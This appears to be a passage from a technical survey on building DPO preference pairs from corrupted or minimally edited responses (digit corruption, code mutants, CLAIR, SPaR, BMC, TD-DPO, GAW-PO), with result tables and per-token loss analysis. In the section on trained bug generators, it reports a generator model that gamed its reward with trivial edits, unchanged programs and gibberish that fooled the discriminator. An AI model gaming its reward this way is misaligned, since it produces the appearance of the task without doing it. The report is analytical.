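Random digits can produce steps that no competent writer would produce. Another of the corrupted steps in the Natalia problem is "25+98 = 12", in which the equation is false and none of the numbers come from the problem. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) uses more careful rules, with six error types drawn up after a diagnostic training run. Applied to 17 × 24, where the correct steps are 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68 and 340 + 68 = 408, they might look like this:

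| Error type | Corrupted solution |
|---|---|
| Calculation slip | 17 × 4 = 58, so 340 + 58 = 398 |
| Number from nowhere | 17 × 9 = 153, so 340 + 153 = 493 |
| Wrong operator | 340 − 68 = 272 |
| Right number in the wrong place | 24 × 4 = 96, so 340 + 96 = 436 |
| Unnecessary extra step | 340 + 68 = 408, then 408 + 17 = 425 |
| Forgotten step | 17 × 20 = 340, so the answer is 340 |

After the change, the program recalculates the later steps, so the error leads to a wrong final answer. A result from Lahlou and colleagues suggests that this recalculation matters. When they extended both responses with the rest of the correct solution, so that the rejected one had a single corrupted step followed by correct ones, GSM8K accuracy fell from 58.30% to 57.01%. This is probably because DPO then lowers the probability of correct steps and a correct final answer along with that of the error. However,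 the six error types come from a study of SFT and reinforcement learning, which did not use them in preference pairs.

A rule can also delete, insert or shuffle whole steps. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) tested all three on SFT data. Deleting more steps lowered accuracy until it reached the base model's level, and inserting steps lowered it to that level and even below. With shuffled steps, the model copied the style of each step but lost the logic connecting them. Models evidently learn how steps fit together, which swapping digits doesn't change, so structural corruption might teach something that PORT's rule cannot. However, these experiments corrupted text that the model learned to imitate, whereas preference training teaches a model to avoid the rejected response.

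Structural changes are also harder to check because some of them, such as swapping 17 × 20 and 17 × 4 or deleting a step that the reader can do in their head, leave the solution correct. Deletion also creates a difference in length that the model can learn from.

Some methods have a language model apply the rule. *Subtle Errors in Reasoning* (2024) prompts a model to change a number, substitute a symbol, drop a term or swap two terms in one step of a solution, without mentioning the error. *SPC* (2025), which trains a critic to find mistakes in reasoning, tells a model to pick an error type from a list and rewrite a correct step so that the mistake is easy to overlook. This gives more natural errors than inserting a random digit, but whether the result is wrong now depends on how the model applies the instructions. Swapping two terms of a sum, for example, does not change its value.

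### Mutating code

Code is well suited to rule-based corruption because running the altered program shows whether its output has changed. The technique comes from mutation testing, in which programmers make small changes to a program, such as turning < into <=, to see whether their tests catch them. *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning* (2025) uses mutants to test models, not train them. It applies each possible change separately and keeps only mutants that run without error and produce a different output. It also discards trivial mutants, such as programs that now return on their second line. Some programs have no mutants that pass these filters.

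Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAPO-Sol*, had no such filter, because their programs often depend on outside files that the dataset lacks. They trained three code models of about 7 billion parameters to write smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain, in the language Solidity. The chosen response is a real contract. They compared three ways of corrupting it:

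- Surface edits rename variables, add comments or insert unused statements.
- General mutations flip comparisons, change arithmetic operators or swap nearby statements.
- Solidity-specific edits target constructs linked to known security flaws. One example removes the line that lets only the owner withdraw the balance.

Each cell gives BLEU, which measures word overlap with the real contract, and then SolidityScore, which compares embeddings.

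| Rejected contracts | CodeLlama | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 31.8 / 0.659 | 28.2 / 0.638 | 38.7 / 0.672 |
| Surface edits | 31.9 / 0.654 | 29.2 / 0.642 | 37.7 / 0.668 |
| General mutations | 32.2 / 0.652 | 28.5 / 0.634 | 39.0 / 0.663 |
| Solidity-specific edits | 36.4 / 0.693 | 31.6 / 0.677 | 41.3 / 0.707 |

Surface edits mostly don't change a contract's behaviour, so many of the rejected responses they produce are false negatives, and training on them had little effect. Training on the general mutations also had little effect, although they do change behaviour.

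The number of edits mattered as well. The Solidity-specific method worked best when it altered a tenth of the eligible places. At seven tenths, BLEU fell below the score without DPO for all three models. This is some of the clearest evidence that a rejected response should stay close to the chosen one, but the measurements are weak. Both metrics give higher scores to contracts that resemble the reference, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that neither shows whether a contract compiles or is secure. Their filter on the rejected contracts only checks for problems such as missing declarations and unbalanced brackets. Some of the targeted edits may be harmless. Replacing "calldata" with "memory", for instance, usually changes how much gas a call uses but not what it does.

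### Training a model to write the bugs

Rules tend to produce the same few bugs, some of them silly. A student project from a 2025 Stanford course on reinforcement learning compared rule-made bugs with bugs from a generator the students trained to write them, using short Python problems with unit tests and models of only 0.5 billion parameters. Their 13 rules produced off-by-one loops and swapped variables, but infinite loops, long pauses and stray requests for input made up 136 of the 385 mutants.

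The generator takes a correct program and writes an altered version. Let $r$ be the share of characters that the two have in common, and let $D$ be the probability that a second model, the discriminator, gives to the altered program being a genuine solution. If the program fails its tests, the generator's reward is

$$R=-\log\big[(1-D)(1-r)+\epsilon\big]$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. If the program passes, the reward is $D+r-3$, which is never above −1. The discriminator keeps training on the generator's output, so in principle the bugs have to become more and more convincing.

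The formula rewards copying the original program more than fooling the discriminator. A failing program with $r = 0.95$ and $D = 0.05$ gets a reward of about 3.05. Raising $D$ to 0.5 lifts the reward to 3.69, but raising $r$ to 0.99 lifts it to 4.66. The generator learned to make tiny edits. It commented out lines, renamed variables, and in one case added a single closing bracket, a syntax error that any Python interpreter would catch. In 44 of 385 cases it returned the original program unchanged. After about four hours of training it collapsed and began writing strings of Russian characters, which the discriminator rated highly because it had only seen code. The students used a version saved before the collapse.

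They then trained a small model with DPO on each kind of negative. Before any further training, the model solved 36.5% of the 405 test problems on the first try. It solved 35.3% after SFT, 41.5% after DPO with rule-made bugs and 42.0% after DPO with the generator's bugs. The gap between the two kinds of bug is two problems. So at this scale the results support using failing programs as rejected responses, but don't show that a trained generator is worth the extra work.

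### Injected errors and a model's own errors

A deeper worry about all these methods is that invented errors may differ from the ones the model makes. Wu, Kapur and colleagues tested this for SFT in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025). They trained three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on four-digit multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles. In a fifth of the training solutions, they inserted wrong steps, each followed by an admission of the mistake and the correct step.

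The inserted errors closely resembled real mistakes, which the team had studied first. Half of the errors inserted into additions were carrying errors. For multiplication, they collected 100 real mistakes from each model and, for each mistake, drew 10,000 artificial errors at the same point in the solution. In 95.3% to 99.0% of cases, at least one artificial error was identical to the real mistake.

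Even so, the training carried over badly to real errors. Qwen2.5 recognised 94% of artificial Sudoku errors but only 8% of real ones. Gemma 3's recognition rate on multiplication fell from 83% to 20%. Qwen2.5 did better on multiplication, recognising 78% of real errors, but it corrected only 40% of them, against 99% of the artificial ones. Wu, Kapur and colleagues conclude that a model's errors depend on context in a way that the injected ones did not reproduce. They also tried prompting language models to write the errors, but the models often pointed out the mistake or wrote unnatural text.

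This shows that a model can learn to recognise the corruption without learning much about its own mistakes, though it doesn't prove that rule-made negatives fail in DPO, because noticing an error is a different task from avoiding one. PORT's random digits imitate real mistakes much more crudely than these do. The step "48/2 = 24" has five digits, so the program has a one in 100,000 chance of drawing a particular plausible slip, such as "48/2 = 26". It will almost always draw something like "32/4 = 19", which a model can rule out without doing any arithmetic, because 32 is not in the question. Most of these negatives are therefore like 908 in the 17 × 24 example, and very few are like 308.

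PORT's method may have worked because learning to copy numbers faithfully from the question raised the score by a few points for a model that solved only 55% of the problems. Or the gain may have come mostly from the extra training on the correct step, with the rejected step hardly mattering, as Pan and colleagues would predict. Lahlou and colleagues did not run DPO with a plainly irrelevant rejected step, which would have helped separate these explanations.

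Stronger models may get less from this kind of pair. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, for example, solves 83.1% of a GSM8K test sample without extra training, according to *Forward versus Backward* (Nikazad and Ramanujan, 2026). Nikazad and Ramanujan sampled real wrong answers for their pairs because they suspected that synthetic ones miss realistic failures.

Corrupting answers by rule also requires a mechanical definition of what counts as wrong. Arithmetic, code with tests, and lists with a known correct set have one. Factual text is harder, because a program that swaps one date for another needs a way to check that the new date is false. Essays and advice have no simple equivalent of changing a digit, so making them slightly worse takes a person or a model that can identify what made them good.

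## What does a minimally edited pair teach a model?

For essays and advice, a person or a language model can make a minimal edit to a response and pair the edited version with the original. The model being trained should then learn only from the part that changed.

### Why unrelated differences matter

A preference pair doesn't include the reason one response is better, so any change to the model that favours the chosen text over the rejected one will lower the DPO loss. Suppose a prompt asks when to plant tomatoes. The chosen response gives the right month in bullet points and ends on a cheerful line, and the rejected response gives the wrong month in one plain paragraph. Training can lower the loss by correcting the planting month, or by making bullet points or cheerful endings more likely. Tomatoes may come up in one pair and bullet points in thousands, so the formatting will probably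 affect the model more.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues call such differences spurious. Some datasets have many of them, such as Stanford Human Preferences, where the two responses are just replies to the same Reddit post.

Huang and Goyal measured how much of this carries over into the trained model. They had GPT-4o-mini name the three most prominent differences between the two responses in each of 200 pairs. In their datasets, only 36% to 43% of these differences involved a relevant feature, such as truthfulness or helpfulness, and also favoured the chosen response. They then compared LLaMA-2-7B-Chat's answers before and after training in the same way. The mix of differences was close to that in the training pairs, for irrelevant features like tone as well as relevant ones.

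One comparison uses the same texts and changes only the labels. Gemma-2-9B-IT and Mistral-7B-Instruct answered the same prompts. In one version of the dataset, a reward model chose the better answer, which was Gemma's about 70% of the time. In the other, the labels were fixed so that Gemma's answer was always chosen, because Gemma is the stronger model. Training on the reward model's labels raised LLaMA-3.2-1B's win rate on AlpacaEval from 14.15% to 20.01%, but training on the fixed labels lowered it to 10.31%. With fixed labels, anything peculiar to Gemma's style perfectly predicts which answer was chosen. Gemma used more emojis, for instance, and the trained model picked up stylistic differences of this kind. The fixed labels also disagree with the reward model on about 30% of pairs, so style may not be the whole cause of the drop.

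This suggests that an unrelated difference does the most damage when it points the same way across many pairs. If the chosen response is more formal in half of the pairs and less formal in the other half, the pushes on formality mostly cancel out, adding noise without teaching the model to prefer either style.

A pair's responses can also be too similar. When Huang and Goyal picked pairs from LLaMA-2-7B-Chat's own answers for closeness alone, ignoring the reward gap, training raised the win rate from 12.57% to 14.81%. When they used both criteria, it rose to 22.41%. The closest pairs lacked useful differences as well as spurious ones. A minimal edit avoids this only if it changes something that affects quality.

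### Improving a bad answer or degrading a good one

The direction of the edit determines which response the model already finds likely.

If the editor improves one of the model's own bad answers, the rejected response is on-policy and contains a mistake that the model really makes, while the chosen response contains words that the model was unlikely to write. Suppose the editor replaces ten tokens that had a probability of 0.8 under the model with ten that have a probability of 0.01, and the other tokens keep their probabilities. The chosen response then starts about 44 log-probability units below the rejected one. The DPO loss depends only on how much this gap changes during training. At a beta of 0.1, the loss has nearly flattened out once the gap has narrowed by 25 units, when the bad answer is still far more likely than the good one. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues saw this in their own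 runs, where the chosen responses in held-out pairs gained on the rejected ones but remained less likely.

If the editor instead degrades one of the model's good answers, the chosen response is the one the model was likely to produce. Raising its probability further teaches the model little, so it has to learn mostly from the rejected response. But the editor invented the error, and the model might never have made it, as with the 908 in the multiplication example. When the starting point is a reference solution, as in PORT's digit corruption, the model may be unlikely to produce either response.

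Degrading a good response is easier than improving a bad one, because almost any editor can spoil an answer, but improving one takes an editor who knows more than the model. A failed improvement leaves two bad responses, one of them labelled as chosen, and a failed degradation produces a false negative, meaning a good response labelled as rejected.

### CLAIR: revising the model's own answers

The best-known test of minimal edits is CLAIR (Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions), which D'Oosterlinck and colleagues introduced in 2024. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 32,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. GPT-4-turbo then revised each answer, with instructions to act as a teacher who makes a student's work clearer, more correct and more engaging with minimal changes, and copies every part that needs no correction. The revision became the chosen response and Llama's answer the rejected one. After the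 team discarded revisions that were badly formatted or changed the length too much, about 29,000 pairs remained.

In D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' example, a user supplies a table of five restaurants, three of them in Paris, and asks how relevant "a restaurant in Paris" is to the table. Llama's answer gives the number in Paris as two in one sentence and three in the next. The revision corrects the two to a three, but it also makes three changes that don't fix an error. It adds a percentage, drops a closing question to the user and inserts a remark about Paris as a culinary capital.

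As controls, the team built three more datasets from the same prompts. Jaccard similarity is the share of all the tokens in two texts that appear in both.

| Dataset | Chosen response | Rejected response | Jaccard similarity (%) | Edit distance (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revised (CLAIR) | GPT-4-turbo's revision of Llama's answer | Llama's answer | 43.11 | 1,108 |
| On-policy judged | The better of two Llama answers, according to GPT-4-turbo | The other Llama answer | 39.06 | 1,258 |
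| Off-policy judged | The better of two answers by other models, as judged in UltraFeedback | The other answer | 18.05 | 1,203 |
| Stronger preferred | GPT-4-turbo's own answer, written from scratch | Llama's answer | 24.35 | 1,607 |

The revised pairs are the most alike on both measures, but they still differ by 1,108 character edits, roughly the length of a 180-word paragraph, which is more than "minimal" suggests. The off-policy pairs have a fairly low edit distance only because their answers are shorter.

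D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each dataset with five losses. DPO, SFT on the chosen responses alone, and a paired version of KTO were existing methods or close to them. Their own APO-zero raises the chosen response's probability and lowers the rejected one's. Their other new loss, APO-down, lowers both but lowers the rejected one more. Each run made 18 passes through the data and saved a checkpoint after each.

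The main test was MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. GPT-3.5-turbo checks whether the model's response matches the answer. On the June 2024 version, which has 988 questions, Llama started at 41.45% and GPT-4-turbo was 17 points ahead. The table shows the best checkpoint's gain in percentage points, first on the June version and then on the August 2024 version, which has different questions.

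| Dataset | DPO | Paired KTO | SFT | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revised (CLAIR) | 0.55 / 5.05 | 2.15 / 4.65 | 0.95 / 2.70 | 7.65 / 5.95 | −1.05 / −1.20 |
| On-policy judged | 4.00 / 5.20 | 2.45 / 5.05 | 0.65 / 4.20 | 4.65 / 5.35 | 3.65 / 4.25 |
| Off-policy judged | 1.10 / 4.30 | −1.00 / 4.05 | −1.95 / 2.85 | 0.80 / 4.65 | 2.70 / 4.80 |
| Stronger preferred | −5.00 / −3.10 | −1.20 / 2.25 | 2.45 / 5.05 | −1.70 / −4.85 | −6.50 / 1.65 |

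The headline result is the gain of 7.65 points from revised pairs with APO-zero, which closes 45% of the distance to GPT-4-turbo.

The comparison between the revised and the stronger-preferred pairs is the best evidence for the argument from spurious differences. In both datasets GPT-4-turbo wrote the chosen response and Llama wrote the rejected one, and the probabilities of the two responses moved similarly during training. Yet DPO on the revised pairs scored 5.55 points higher on the June questions and 8.15 points higher on the August ones than DPO on the stronger-preferred pairs. SFT on GPT-4-turbo's own answers raised the score by 2.45 and 5.05 points, more than SFT on the revisions did, so the damage came from contrasting those answers with Llama's. Every difference between the two models' writing habits marked the chosen response, just as Gemma's emojis did in Huang and Goyal's work.

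### How much of the gain comes from the small edits?

The case for revised pairs over ordinary judged pairs is much weaker. With DPO, the loss most developers would have used, on-policy judged pairs beat the revised pairs by 4.00 to 0.55 on the June questions and by 5.20 to 5.05 on the August ones. The revised pairs score higher only with APO-zero, and by just 0.6 points on the August questions (5.95 to 5.35). Both August gaps are smaller than the sampling error on a single score, which is around 1.6 points for a test of about 1,000 questions.

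D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest why DPO is a poor fit for the revised pairs. DPO behaved like APO-zero early in training and like APO-down later. APO-down lowers the probability of the chosen response, which is undesirable when that response is a stronger model's correction.

The gains in the table are also the best of 18 checkpoints, picked by their score on the test questions, which favours runs whose scores fluctuate. Averaged over all 18 checkpoints, the revised pairs with APO-zero gained 2.93 points on the June questions and 4.39 on the August ones. With DPO, they lost 1.68 and gained 2.77, respectively, while on-policy judged pairs gained 0.56 and 2.71. The averages support APO-zero's ranking, though the improvement is much smaller than 7.65.

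Similarity in wording doesn't explain the pattern of results either. The on-policy judged pairs are almost as similar as the revised ones (39.06 against 43.11). The off-policy pairs are the least similar, but they did no serious harm with DPO and improved results by 4.30 points on the August questions. The answers in the off-policy pairs come from a variety of models, so the chosen responses don't share one model's habits.

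The revised pairs also differ from the judged pairs in that a much stronger model wrote the chosen responses. The better of two Llama answers is only slightly better than a typical Llama answer, whereas a GPT-4-turbo revision may be far better. Pan and colleagues found that better chosen responses help consistently, which could explain the revised pairs' lead with APO-zero. Separating the two explanations would require varying the size of the edits while holding the quality of the chosen response fixed. The stronger-preferred control comes closest, but it also introduces a consistent difference in style.

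The breakdown of the 7.65-point gain by question source is also a little odd. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions that supplies 267 of the 988 questions, rose from 34.3% to 49.2%, which accounts for about four of the 7.65 points. On the 231 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, accuracy fell from 43.7% to 39.0%. GPT-4-turbo's revisions of unrelated answers are unlikely to have taught Llama that many new facts. More probably they changed how it presents the facts it already had, but this is a guess.

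On AlpacaEval, with a correction for length, DPO training on the on-policy judged pairs produced a larger gain than DPO training on the revised pairs (4.98 against 2.65). The judged pairs' best result with any loss was also higher (7.63 against 5.08). D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trust this benchmark less, partly because a language model judges the answers without a reference and partly because the length correction may fail when a model always writes longer answers than the baseline.

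They also tested two losses that treat each response separately, so the two halves of a pair no longer appear together. For APO-zero, this cut the revised pairs' best gains from 7.65 and 5.95 to 1.40 and 3.20, but left those of the on-policy judged pairs about the same. That is what one would expect if a small edit is informative only next to the original. With KTO, however, revised responses did better unpaired (3.75 and 5.80) than paired (2.15 and 4.65), so the evidence is mixed.

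### Later experiments with edited pairs

*SPaR* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) isolates the spurious difference in two toy tasks. In one, the prompt asks for a certain number of a given letter, in either case. The rejected response is always lowercase and has the wrong count. The chosen response is lowercase in the edited pairs and uppercase in the other pairs. Models trained on the other pairs quickly started writing capitals and improved less at counting than models trained on the edited pairs.

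The other task asks for a story with a given first and last sentence. The chosen response has both sentences, and the rejected response lacks one. Training worked when both responses told the same story, but it left the model worse than before when they told different stories. A change of story shouldn't push the model in any consistent direction, so this result suggests that even random differences can do harm, at least when the difference that matters is one sentence in a whole story.

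Their full method applies the idea to real instructions. A model answers a prompt with several constraints, and a second copy, the refiner, judges the answer. If the answer fails, the refiner searches through a tree of successive revisions until it finds one that it accepts. The failed answer becomes the rejected response and the accepted revision becomes the chosen one. This stage needs no stronger model, though one supplied the data for the initial SFT. Three rounds of training raised LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct from 77.9% to 81.8% on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. Without the refined pairs, the share of IFEval prompts that the model followed completely was 2.6 points lower, or about 14 of the 541. On FollowBench, which tests more subjective constraints, the score without them was 3.1 points lower, slightly below the model's score before preference training.

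As in CLAIR, the refined pairs were only slightly more alike than independently sampled ones, with a string similarity of 0.90 against 0.85. The refiner also accepts too many of its own corrections. In a test on 200 answers, the refiner from the last round accepted 90.5% of its corrections, but GPT-4o accepted only 79%, so some responses labeled as chosen probably still break the instruction.

*TD-DPO* (Lai, Lai and colleagues, 2026) builds its pairs by editing both good and bad responses. It trains Chinese-language models to conduct therapy dialogues with autistic children, where a common failure is going along with a child's mistake. GPT-4.1 first writes a wrong or evasive reply for the child, such as "apples are blue", and the therapist model responds. If the response affirms the mistake or follows the child off the topic, it becomes the rejected response and GPT-4.1 minimally corrects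 it to make the chosen one. If the response is sound, it becomes the chosen one and GPT-4.1 minimally spoils it to make the rejected one. One response in every pair therefore starts out as the therapist model's own text. An autism specialist removed about 9% of the pairs, leaving 912 for training and 182 for testing.

On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, DPO on these pairs raised the share of test replies that did not give in to the child from 58.2% to 86.8%. SFT on the chosen responses alone reached only 68.1%, so the rejected responses contributed a lot. When the team rebuilt the pairs without telling GPT-4.1 to keep its edits small, DPO reached 84.1%, a difference of five of the 182 test replies. Four other preference losses also did better with the minimal edits, by two to eight replies, but all five comparisons share the same data and the effect is small.

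Even the minimal edits often rewrote most of the sentence. Responses average 13 to 17 characters, and the two responses in a training pair were only 47% similar when the child made a factual error. They were 26% similar when the child changed the subject, because changing one word isn't enough to steer a conversation back to its topic.

DPO on these short pairs also made the model's replies longer, from 9.5 to 17.8 tokens on average, and raised the rate of repeated four-word sequences from about 1% to 4%. Lai and colleagues link this to changes in the probabilities of words that the two responses share, and they propose a loss that gives those words less weight.

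D'Oosterlinck and colleagues expected a trade-off in the size of edits, because a larger revision can improve a response more but also introduces more differences. They suggested comparing revisions of increasing intensity. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) makes a similar comparison with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. People mark the passages they dislike in a response, and a series of edits then improves those passages one at a time. Training on pairs that differ by a single edit worked better than training on ordinary pairs of two ranked responses, and pairing the original with the fully edited version worked better still.

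The experiment had only 277 responses, so it can't settle the question, but the result fits the other evidence fairly well. Each step of the rewrite fixes something a reader objected to, so the complete rewrite differs from the original in many places, mostly for the better. If that is why it worked, an editor should avoid changes that don't improve the answer but doesn't need to limit the number of improvements.

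## Which tokens does the loss act on when two answers are nearly the same?

DPO compares whole responses, but a network learns token by token, so the effect of a small edit depends on how the loss is spread over the tokens. Suppose the prompt is "How many eggs fit in four boxes of 12?" The chosen response is "12 × 4 = 48. That is the total for all four boxes." The rejected response has 46 in place of 48. If we assume again that the model writes numbers digit by digit, the two responses differ in only one token, which is 8 in the chosen response and 6 in the rejected one.

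### One differing token

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pair-wise Data for Direct Preference Optimization*, write the DPO loss as a sum over tokens, which makes the effect of a single edit easy to work out. Let $c$ be the prompt plus the shared opening "12 × 4 = 4", and let $s_1,\dots,s_n$ be the tokens after the differing digit. The gap between the two log-probabilities is

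$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(8 \mid c)}{\pi_\theta(6 \mid c)}+\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_t \mid c,8,s_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(s_t \mid c,6,s_{<t})}$$

The opening that both responses share contributes nothing to the loss at any point in training. Its tokens follow the same context in both responses, so the model being trained gives them equal log-probabilities, which subtract to zero. The same is true of the reference model.

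At the differing digit, the network first computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, called a logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The 8 and the 6 share the softmax's denominator, so it cancels too:

$$\log\pi_\theta(8 \mid c)-\log\pi_\theta(6 \mid c)=z_8-z_6$$

The gradient of this gap is +1 for the logit of 8, −1 for the logit of 6 and 0 for every other logit, whatever the tokens' probabilities. DPO multiplies it by $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, which is 0.05 at the first step if beta is 0.1. In SFT, the gradient on the correct token's logit is one minus the token's probability, so it shrinks as the model becomes confident. The DPO gradient shrinks only as the margin $m$ grows.

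Half of a pair's training signal can therefore go to a token the model would almost never write. Suppose the model gives the 8 a probability of 0.90, the 6 a probability of 0.06 and the digit 1 a probability of 0.0001. If training raises the logit of 8 by one and lowers the logit of 6 by one, the probability of 8 rises to 0.975 and that of 6 falls to 0.009. If the rejected response had ended in 41 instead, training would lower the logit of 1 rather than 6. The probability of 8 would then rise to 0.961, and the 6, the more likely mistake, would stay at 0.024. All of that improvement comes from raising the 8, which SFT could also have done. But the loss falls by the same amount in both cases, so the pair's weight in later steps shrinks equally.

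In this simplified picture, the probability of the 8 can only rise. A real network computes all its logits with shared parameters, which makes likelihood displacement possible.

### The identical sentence after the error

The sentence about the four boxes is the same in both responses, but its terms in the loss don't cancel because it follows 48 in one and 46 in the other. The loss raises the probability of each word after 48 and lowers the probability of the same word after 46.

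These pushes can add up to more than the push on the digit. Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) calculate in *GAW-PO* that a single token's gradient on the logits has total size $2(1-p)$, where $p$ is the token's probability. If the sentence has ten tokens with a probability of 0.8 each, its two copies receive a total push of 8, against 2 at the differing digit. Much of this cancels inside the network because the hidden embeddings in the two copies are similar. The remainder trains the model to give the sentence a lower probability after 46 than after 48.

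The sentence isn't wrong, so lowering its probability teaches the model nothing about multiplication. DPO also lowers the probability of correct reasoning that builds on a mistake. If the rejected response went on to say that 46 eggs minus 6 leaves 40, DPO would lower the probability of a correct subtraction. This probably happened with the correct steps that Lahlou and colleagues added after a corrupted one.

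The position of the edit therefore matters as well as its size. An error in the first sentence exposes the entire response to the loss, while one in the last few words has almost no text after it. One remedy is to cut both responses off soon after the error. Step-DPO, a 2024 method that Dutulescu and colleagues describe, finds the first wrong step in a solution and contrasts it with a correct step that follows the same correct opening. A person or a strong model has to locate the wrong step first.

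### BMC: rewriting the pair and weighting what changed

Other methods keep the full responses and give some tokens more weight than others. BMC (Jiang et al., 2024) changes both the data and the loss. Given a prompt and its chosen and rejected responses, GPT-4 corrects the rejected one, changing as few words as possible and using the chosen one as a guide. The corrected version replaces the original chosen response. This resembles CLAIR, except that the editing model has a good answer to copy from.

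For question answering and maths, the rejected responses were the SFT model's answers, and the chosen ones were reference solutions. GPT-4 judged 31% of the question-answering responses and 43% of the maths responses good enough to leave unchanged. Jiang and colleagues dropped these pairs, many of which would have been false negatives, from the data for every method they compared.

BMC then finds the tokens that differ between the two responses by edit distance and gives each one the weight

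$$\lambda_t=1+\min\left(\frac{1}{p_t},\,\delta\right)$$

where $p_t$ is the token's current probability and $\delta$ is a cap between 2 and 3, depending on the task. All other tokens keep a weight of 1. At the cap of 2.5 that BMC used for maths, the 8 in the example gets a weight of 2.1 and the 6 gets 3.5. The pushes on the two logits are then about +3.4 and −3.4 instead of +1 and −1.

The formula is based on the assumption that the error lies where the model gives the text a low probability. Jiang and colleagues grouped the changed tokens of rejected responses into spans and found that the first token of a wrong span usually had a low probability, while the later tokens were much more likely. The later tokens follow naturally from the first, so most of the penalty should fall on the first token.

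BMC's weighting works less well when someone has invented the error. A digit with a probability of 0.0001 gets the maximum weight, so BMC would put the most emphasis on the rule-made negatives the model learns least from. The weighting also works less well for confident mistakes. In Lai and colleagues' therapy dialogues, changed tokens had an average probability of 0.39 and shared tokens 0.61, but a tenth of the changed tokens were above 0.93. BMC would give those a weight of about 2.1, close to its minimum, although they are the errors the model is most likely to repeat.

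Jiang and colleagues tested the rewriting and the weighting separately. The question-answering and maths columns each show Llama-2-7B's average accuracy on four benchmarks. The other columns show Llama-3-8B's win rates against GPT-4 Turbo. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Question answering | Maths | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
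| SFT only | 59.0 | 47.6 | 7.5 | 4.7 | 2.6 |
| DPO, original pairs | 61.3 | 48.3 | 16.0 | 14.8 | 17.6 |
| DPO, rewritten pairs | 63.4 | 49.1 | 20.6 | 14.4 | 16.8 |
| Weighted loss, original pairs | 62.5 | 48.8 | 17.7 | 15.2 | 17.9 |
| Weighted loss, rewritten pairs (BMC) | 65.1 | 49.6 | 22.4 | 16.8 | 18.1 |

In the first three columns, the rewritten pairs contribute more than the weights do. But the gains on open-ended instructions depend on the length correction. Without it, DPO trained on the rewritten pairs did slightly worse than DPO trained on the original ones, as it did on Arena-Hard. Training on the rewritten pairs made AlpacaEval answers about a quarter shorter, which the correction rewards.

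The rewritten pairs were not very close either. Jiang and colleagues sorted UltraFeedback into six equal parts by normalised edit distance, where 0 means identical texts. The closest part averaged 0.57 before rewriting and 0.45 after it. Nearly half the text still differed, so we can learn little from the experiment about pairs like 48 and 46.

Jiang and colleagues also tried the opposite direction, using GPT-4 to degrade the chosen response. This scored 64.6% on question answering and 48.7% on maths, a little below the main version. They suspect that language models are poor at imitating real mistakes, because GPT-4's degraded responses were less similar to the original bad ones (0.73) than the corrected responses were to the original good ones (0.88).

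### TD-DPO: weighting only the rejected response

TD-DPO uses fixed weights. It repeatedly finds the longest stretch of text that the two responses have in common and treats the rest as edited. In the rejected response, edited tokens get a weight of 2 and shared tokens get 0.5. Every token in the chosen response keeps a weight of 1.

The method assumes that the fault is in a small edited part of the rejected response. Lai and colleagues checked this by having GPT-4o mark the smallest part of each faulty reply that went along with the child. Across 503 such replies, the marked part averaged 43% of the characters, so the fault was only loosely local.

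Weighting the tokens of only one response stops the shared opening from cancelling. With a weight of 0.5 on the rejected response, the opening counts fully in the chosen response and half in the rejected one, so the loss raises its probability with a net weight of 0.5, much like weak SFT. If the weight applies to the chosen response instead, the sign flips and training lowers the probability of a good opening.

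Lai and colleagues ran these variants, and a version of DPO that ignores shared tokens altogether, on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The push on the opening is calculated here from their weights. The next column gives the number of the 182 test replies that did not give in to the child, and the last gives the rate of repeated four-word sequences.

| Variant | Push on the shared opening | Sound replies | Repetition |
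|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 158 | 4.13% |
| DPO without shared tokens | 0 | 160 | 0.45% |
| Weights on both responses | 0 | 164 | 1.41% |
| Weights on the chosen response only | −0.5 | 147 | 5.28% |
| Weights on the rejected response only (TD-DPO) | +0.5 | 168 | 0.33% |

Removing the shared tokens barely changed the number of sound replies but nearly eliminated the repetition. This is good evidence that DPO's rambling on these pairs comes from those tokens. The end-of-reply marker may be part of the problem, because it is a shared token that comes after the error in almost every pair. Lai and colleagues found that DPO made the model much less likely to stop where a reference reply ends, and that TD-DPO largely restored the earlier behaviour.

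The three weighted variants rank in the order expected from how strongly each one pushes on the opening. Lai and colleagues explain the ranking by how far each variant moves the shared tokens away from the SFT model, and found the largest movement when the weights applied only to the chosen response. The gap of four replies between the best two variants is too small to mean much.

TD-DPO also beat DPO on two other models, with 8 and 9 billion parameters. According to a human expert, it raised the share of sound replies from about 80% to 89% on one and from 81% to 91% on the other. But the weights of 2 and 0.5 came from a grid search, and Lai and colleagues describe only a training set and a test set, so the tuning probably favoured their method.

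### GAW-PO: checking which penalties hurt the chosen response

GAW-PO (Dutulescu et al., October 2026) compares parameter changes rather than texts. For each rejected token, it computes the change in the model's parameters that would make the token more likely. It then compares this with the change that would make the chosen response more likely, and with the average of such changes over all the chosen responses in the dataset. If the changes point the same way, penalising the rejected token would also make the chosen response less likely, so the token gets a lower weight.

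Let $s_t$ be the larger of the two similarities, each a dot product between gradients. The weight is

$$w_t=\sigma\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_{t'}|s_{t'}|}\right)$$

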